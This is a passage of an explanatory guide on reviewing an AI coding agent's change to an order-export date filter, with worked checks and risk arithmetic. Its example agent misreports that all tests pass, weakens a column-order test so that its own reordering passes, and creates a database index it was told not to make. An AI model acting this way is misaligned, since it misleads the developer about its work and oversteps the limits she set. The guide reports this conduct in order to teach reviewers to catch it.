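The agent's report contains five claims: the filter exists, it works for any two dates, the column order is unchanged, the database structure is unchanged, and all tests pass. Most of these match a statement on the developer's list, so she already knows how to check them. She also notices that the report doesn't mention exports without dates, and that "all tests pass" could mean only the tests the agent chose to run.

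Yang and colleagues suggest a question for each of their categories of false report, which cover most of what could be wrong here. When the agent claims success, the reviewer asks which conditions it has established. When it reports a test result, she asks what the record shows and whether it belongs to the version she is about to accept. Yang and colleagues recommend doing this routinely, not just when something looks suspicious, and checking most closely the claims that affect what people will merge or rely on. For this change, the claim to check most closely is the one about column order, because the bookkeeper's software depends on it.

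These questions are proposals, and Yang and colleagues have not tested whether they help reviewers.

### Changed tests and new dependencies first

GitHub's guides differ on what to do next. *Review AI-generated code* recommends always running the automated tests first. *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* sets out a ten-minute review that begins with the list of changed files, then covers changes to tests and build settings, and only then the application's code. The second order makes more sense for an agent's work, because a passing test means little if the agent has weakened it. The developer can save time by starting the full test suite and reading the file list while it runs.

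The agent changed three files. Two of them are short:

```
tests/test_export.py
- assert header == ["order_id", "customer", "total", "placed_at"]
+ assert set(header) == {"order_id", "customer", "total", "placed_at"}

requirements.txt
+ dateparser
```

The old test required the four column names in a fixed order. The new one compares them as a set, which has no order, so it would pass however the agent arranged them. The developer therefore looks for the column list in the third file:

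```
export/orders.py
- COLUMNS = ["order_id", "customer", "total", "placed_at"]
+ COLUMNS = ["order_id", "placed_at", "customer", "total"]
```

The agent moved the date next to the order number, so the accounting software would now read dates as customer names. The only test that could have caught this error no longer detects it.

Microsoft (2025) advises its .NET developers to guard against unnecessary changes to existing tests, and to prefer tests that require specific values. GitHub's ten-minute guide is stricter. It advises against merging any change that weakens the automatic checks, including by removing, renaming or skipping tests, until someone justifies it. Some edits to tests are legitimate. A request to add a column, for example, would have required changing the old test. The reviewer needs to ask whether the request required the edit, and in this session it required leaving the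 test unchanged.

The file requirements.txt lists the outside packages the program needs. GitHub's documentation recommends checking that a new package exists, is maintained, and has a licence that suits the project. Models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker could publish malicious code under one of them. This package is real, but nothing in the finished code uses it.

For changes that add new functions, GitHub also suggests searching the project for existing ones that do the same job. This change adds none.

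None of these guides reports a trial of the order it recommends. *All Smoke, No Alarm* indirectly supports looking at tests early, since it found weak or missing checks in most of the test changes that agents made. But it did not examine whether reviewers who start with the tests find more defects.

### Searching the log instead of reading it

Few people would read 140 steps closely. The developer searches for four things: commands that failed, tests that did not run, commands that affected something outside the project's files, and edits made after the last test run. She finds these entries:

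```
 41  pip install dateparser         installed
 77  psql shop_dev -c "CREATE INDEX orders_date ON orders (placed_at)"
                                    CREATE INDEX
118  pytest                         stopped after 120 seconds
121  pytest tests/test_export.py    11 passed, 1 skipped
134  edit export/orders.py          2 lines changed
```

At step 118 the agent started the whole test suite with pytest, but the harness stopped the run after two minutes. The agent then ran only the export tests, so "all tests pass" refers to 11 tests in one file. It edited the export code again at step 134, so even those 11 results are for an earlier version of the code.

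In his repair experiments, Gao counted a repair as complete only if the most recent result for each required test was a pass on the final version of the code. If a run broke down before reaching the test, he recorded the result as unknown. Jarmak similarly ties each result to a particular version of the code, the version of the check and the environment in which it ran. By either standard, the agent has produced no test result for the code it handed over.

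The skipped test is harmless. The diff adds no instruction to skip it, so it was already being skipped before the session.

Step 77 is more serious. The agent added an index to the development database, although the developer had told it not to change the database structure. The index doesn't appear in the diff. The export may now run quickly on her machine but slowly on the live site, which doesn't have the index. Undoing the agent's edits won't remove the index. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's checkpoints restore only files changed with its editing tools, not anything changed by a shell command. The developer deletes the index herself.

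Her own run of the whole suite has now finished, and 3 of 412 tests failed. The code for a weekly sales email calls the same export function without dates, which the function now requires. That code isn't in the diff because the agent didn't change it.

The developer could have learned some of this sooner by asking for a different kind of report. Anthropic recommends having the agent show its evidence, such as the command it ran and the output. OpenAI's published template for routine operations calls for proof of the result and exactly what succeeded, what failed and what needs a human decision. A faithful report in that style would have read, "The 11 active export tests passed before my last edit. The full suite timed out." It is untested whether such reports lead people to make better decisions, and Yang and colleagues say the same of their own similar proposal.

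### One test for the likeliest misunderstanding

The developer still has to find out whether the filter works. GitHub's ten-minute guide suggests following the most important piece of logic from input to output, with attention to boundary values, and calls this the step that reviewers can't skip. Real Python's *Review AI-generated code* also recommends reading the trickiest parts first, because most people start to lose focus after about 400 lines or an hour. In this change, the important part is a single database query:

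```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE placed_at BETWEEN '2026-03-01' AND '2026-03-31'
```

The export leaves out orders placed after midnight at the start of 31 March, such as one placed at three that afternoon. The query looks right because BETWEEN includes both of the values given, but the database stores a time with each order and interprets '2026-03-31' as midnight at the start of that day.

A developer who doesn't know this about databases could still find the problem by asking which words in the request have more than one meaning. "Date" could be the day a customer ordered, paid or received the goods. The end date could include that day or stop just before it. She picks the misunderstanding that is easiest to make and would do the most harm, then writes a test that tells the two meanings apart:

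```
def test_export_includes_the_whole_last_day(db):
    add_order(db, order_id=7, placed_at="2026-03-31 15:00")
    result = export_orders(db, "2026-03-01", "2026-03-31")
    assert 7 in order_ids(result)
```

The test fails. A test with an order from 15 March would have passed and revealed nothing.

Willison, in *Red/green TDD*, recommends writing tests before the code and confirming that they fail at first. GitHub asks for a test that fails on the old code, which is a good rule for bug fixes but a weaker one for new features, because any test of a date filter will fail on code that has no date filter. In this session, the more informative result is that the test fails on the agent's faulty version and later passes on the corrected one.

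The evidence for this step comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Participants fixed most of the silent defects that one of their checks could expose, and very few of the others. Better programmers may have been more likely both to think of the right check and to fix the defect, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

Few people seem to work this way. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) examined how scientists who program check AI-written code. In 52.8% of their accounts, they ran the code to see if it worked; in 19.4%, they read it; and in only 2.8%, they mentioned unit tests or a test suite. Some may have tried well-chosen examples without calling them tests.

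### Accept, return or discard

The developer can't accept the change, because several statements on her list are false. She returns it instead of discarding it, since the general approach is sound and she can name each fault. She adds her new test to the project and sends one list of corrections:

- restore the column order and the original test;
- include the whole of the last day;
- make the dates optional;
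- remove the unused package;
- run the whole suite with a longer time limit and show the end of the output.

A single list means that she has to review the corrections only once.

Discarding makes more sense when the agent has misunderstood the task or keeps failing to fix the same problem. After two failed corrections, Anthropic recommends starting a new session with a better request, because the failed attempts take up space in the text the model works from. Anthropic says a clean session "almost always" does better, but gives no figures. GitHub suggests asking for smaller pieces if a pull request touches more than five unrelated files, or if the reviewer can't describe its purpose in one sentence.

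Jarmak treats a correction as a new candidate that needs its own verdict, so when the corrected version arrives, the developer runs the whole suite again, including her new test. Everything passes. If the team has a colleague review changes before merging, she can now ask for that review. Willison, in *Anti-patterns*, objects to people who open pull requests without reviewing the agent's code themselves, because that leaves the real work to somebody else.

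### How much risk is left after a passing check

A passing check lowers the chance of a defect by an amount that depends on how many defects the check would catch. Let p be the probability of a defect before the check, and d the share of defects that the check detects. If the check never raises a false alarm, the probability of a defect after it passes is:

```
p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)
```

Suppose p is 20% and d is 60%. Of 1,000 such changes, 200 are defective. The check catches 120 of them and passes the other 80, along with all 800 good changes. A change that passes therefore has a 9.1% risk of being defective (80 in 880).

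| Checks passed | Defective changes that remain | Good changes | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One that detects 60% | 80 | 800 | 9.1% |
| The same check twice | 80 | 800 | 9.1% |
| That check and an independent one that detects 70% | 24 | 800 | 2.9% |

Running the same tests again on the same code will miss the same 80 defects they missed the first time, but a person who rereads the code might notice something new.

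The 20% is an assumption, but it is close to a published estimate: Shen and colleagues calculated that about 17% of agents' changes to Django were wrong even though they had passed their tests. The 60% may be too high. Participants in the silent-defect experiment fixed 39% of the defects overall, which would leave a risk of 13%. Their success on individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%, which would leave a risk anywhere from 19% down to 6%. A reviewer seldom knows which kind of defect she is facing, so the result is only a rough guide.

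The formula also assumes no false alarms, which is fair for a well-written test but not for every AI reviewer. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which eight models reviewed scientific code with planted defects. Each caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects and wrongly rejected between 0 and 40 of the 69 sound changes. The model that caught the most defects also raised the most false alarms. If 20% of changes were defective, a change approved by that model would have only about a 1% chance of being defective, but about 70% of its rejections would be mistakes. Anthropic also warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and suggests asking only for problems that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

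### What makes a second check independent

The risk drops to 2.9% only if the second check is independent, meaning that it catches 70% of the defects the first one missed, just as it would of any others. Real checks usually miss some of the same defects, because a defect that is hard for one reviewer to see tends to be hard for the next. If the second check caught only 30% of the remaining 80 defects, the risk would be 6.5%.

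*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) gives some idea of how much reviewers' findings overlap. A single AI review session found 57% of the known defects in five pieces of work, and a panel of three AI reviewers with different roles found 84%. If reviewers worked independently and each found 57%, two would together find 82% and three would find 92%. The third reviewer on the panel therefore seems to have added very little, although five pieces of work from one project are weak evidence.

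Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends running the final check in a fresh session, which is better than asking the agent to recheck its own work. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) answers its title question with "They Don't". But a fresh session may still share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

A check that uses a different source of information is more likely to be independent. The developer could export the March orders and compare their total with the statement from the shop's card payment processor. If the export were missing a day, the totals would differ, even if she and the agent had both misunderstood how the database handles dates.

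### When to stop checking

Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* argues that reviewing every line by hand can't keep up once agents write most of the code, so reviewers need a way to decide which changes deserve more time. One way is to do another check if the chance that it catches a defect, multiplied by the cost of missing that defect, is greater than the cost of the check.

Suppose each check takes ten minutes and is independent of the others.

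| Next check | Chance that it catches a defect | Worth doing if a missed defect would cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| First, detects 60% | 12% | 1.4 hours |
| Second, detects 70% | 6.4% | 2.6 hours |
| Third, detects 50% | 1.5% | 11 hours |

If staff use the export only for a rough sales chart, a missing day might waste an hour of someone's time, and by this rule not even the first check is worth its ten minutes. If the bookkeeper uses it for the monthly accounts, a mistake could take a day to find and fix, which justifies the second check but not the third. If the shop later uses the same filter to choose which old orders to delete permanently, the loss could be far greater, and all three checks are worthwhile.

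The published advice supports the general idea but not these particular numbers. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the people they interviewed already checked less when little was at stake, and suggest that future tools should account for stakes, familiarity and reversibility. But people may misjudge the stakes or the strength of the evidence. A developer who has seen 412 tests pass may feel that the risk is close to zero even when none of them covers the mistake she should worry about.

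A missed defect does less harm if the change can be undone, which can justify ending the review sooner. GitHub advises reviewers to ask for a rollback plan when a change is risky. For the deletion job, the developer could take a backup and have the job list the orders it would delete before deleting any. These precautions may help more than a fourth check, since they also limit the damage from defects that no check would have found. They work only if somebody reads the list, or notices the missing orders while the backup still exists.
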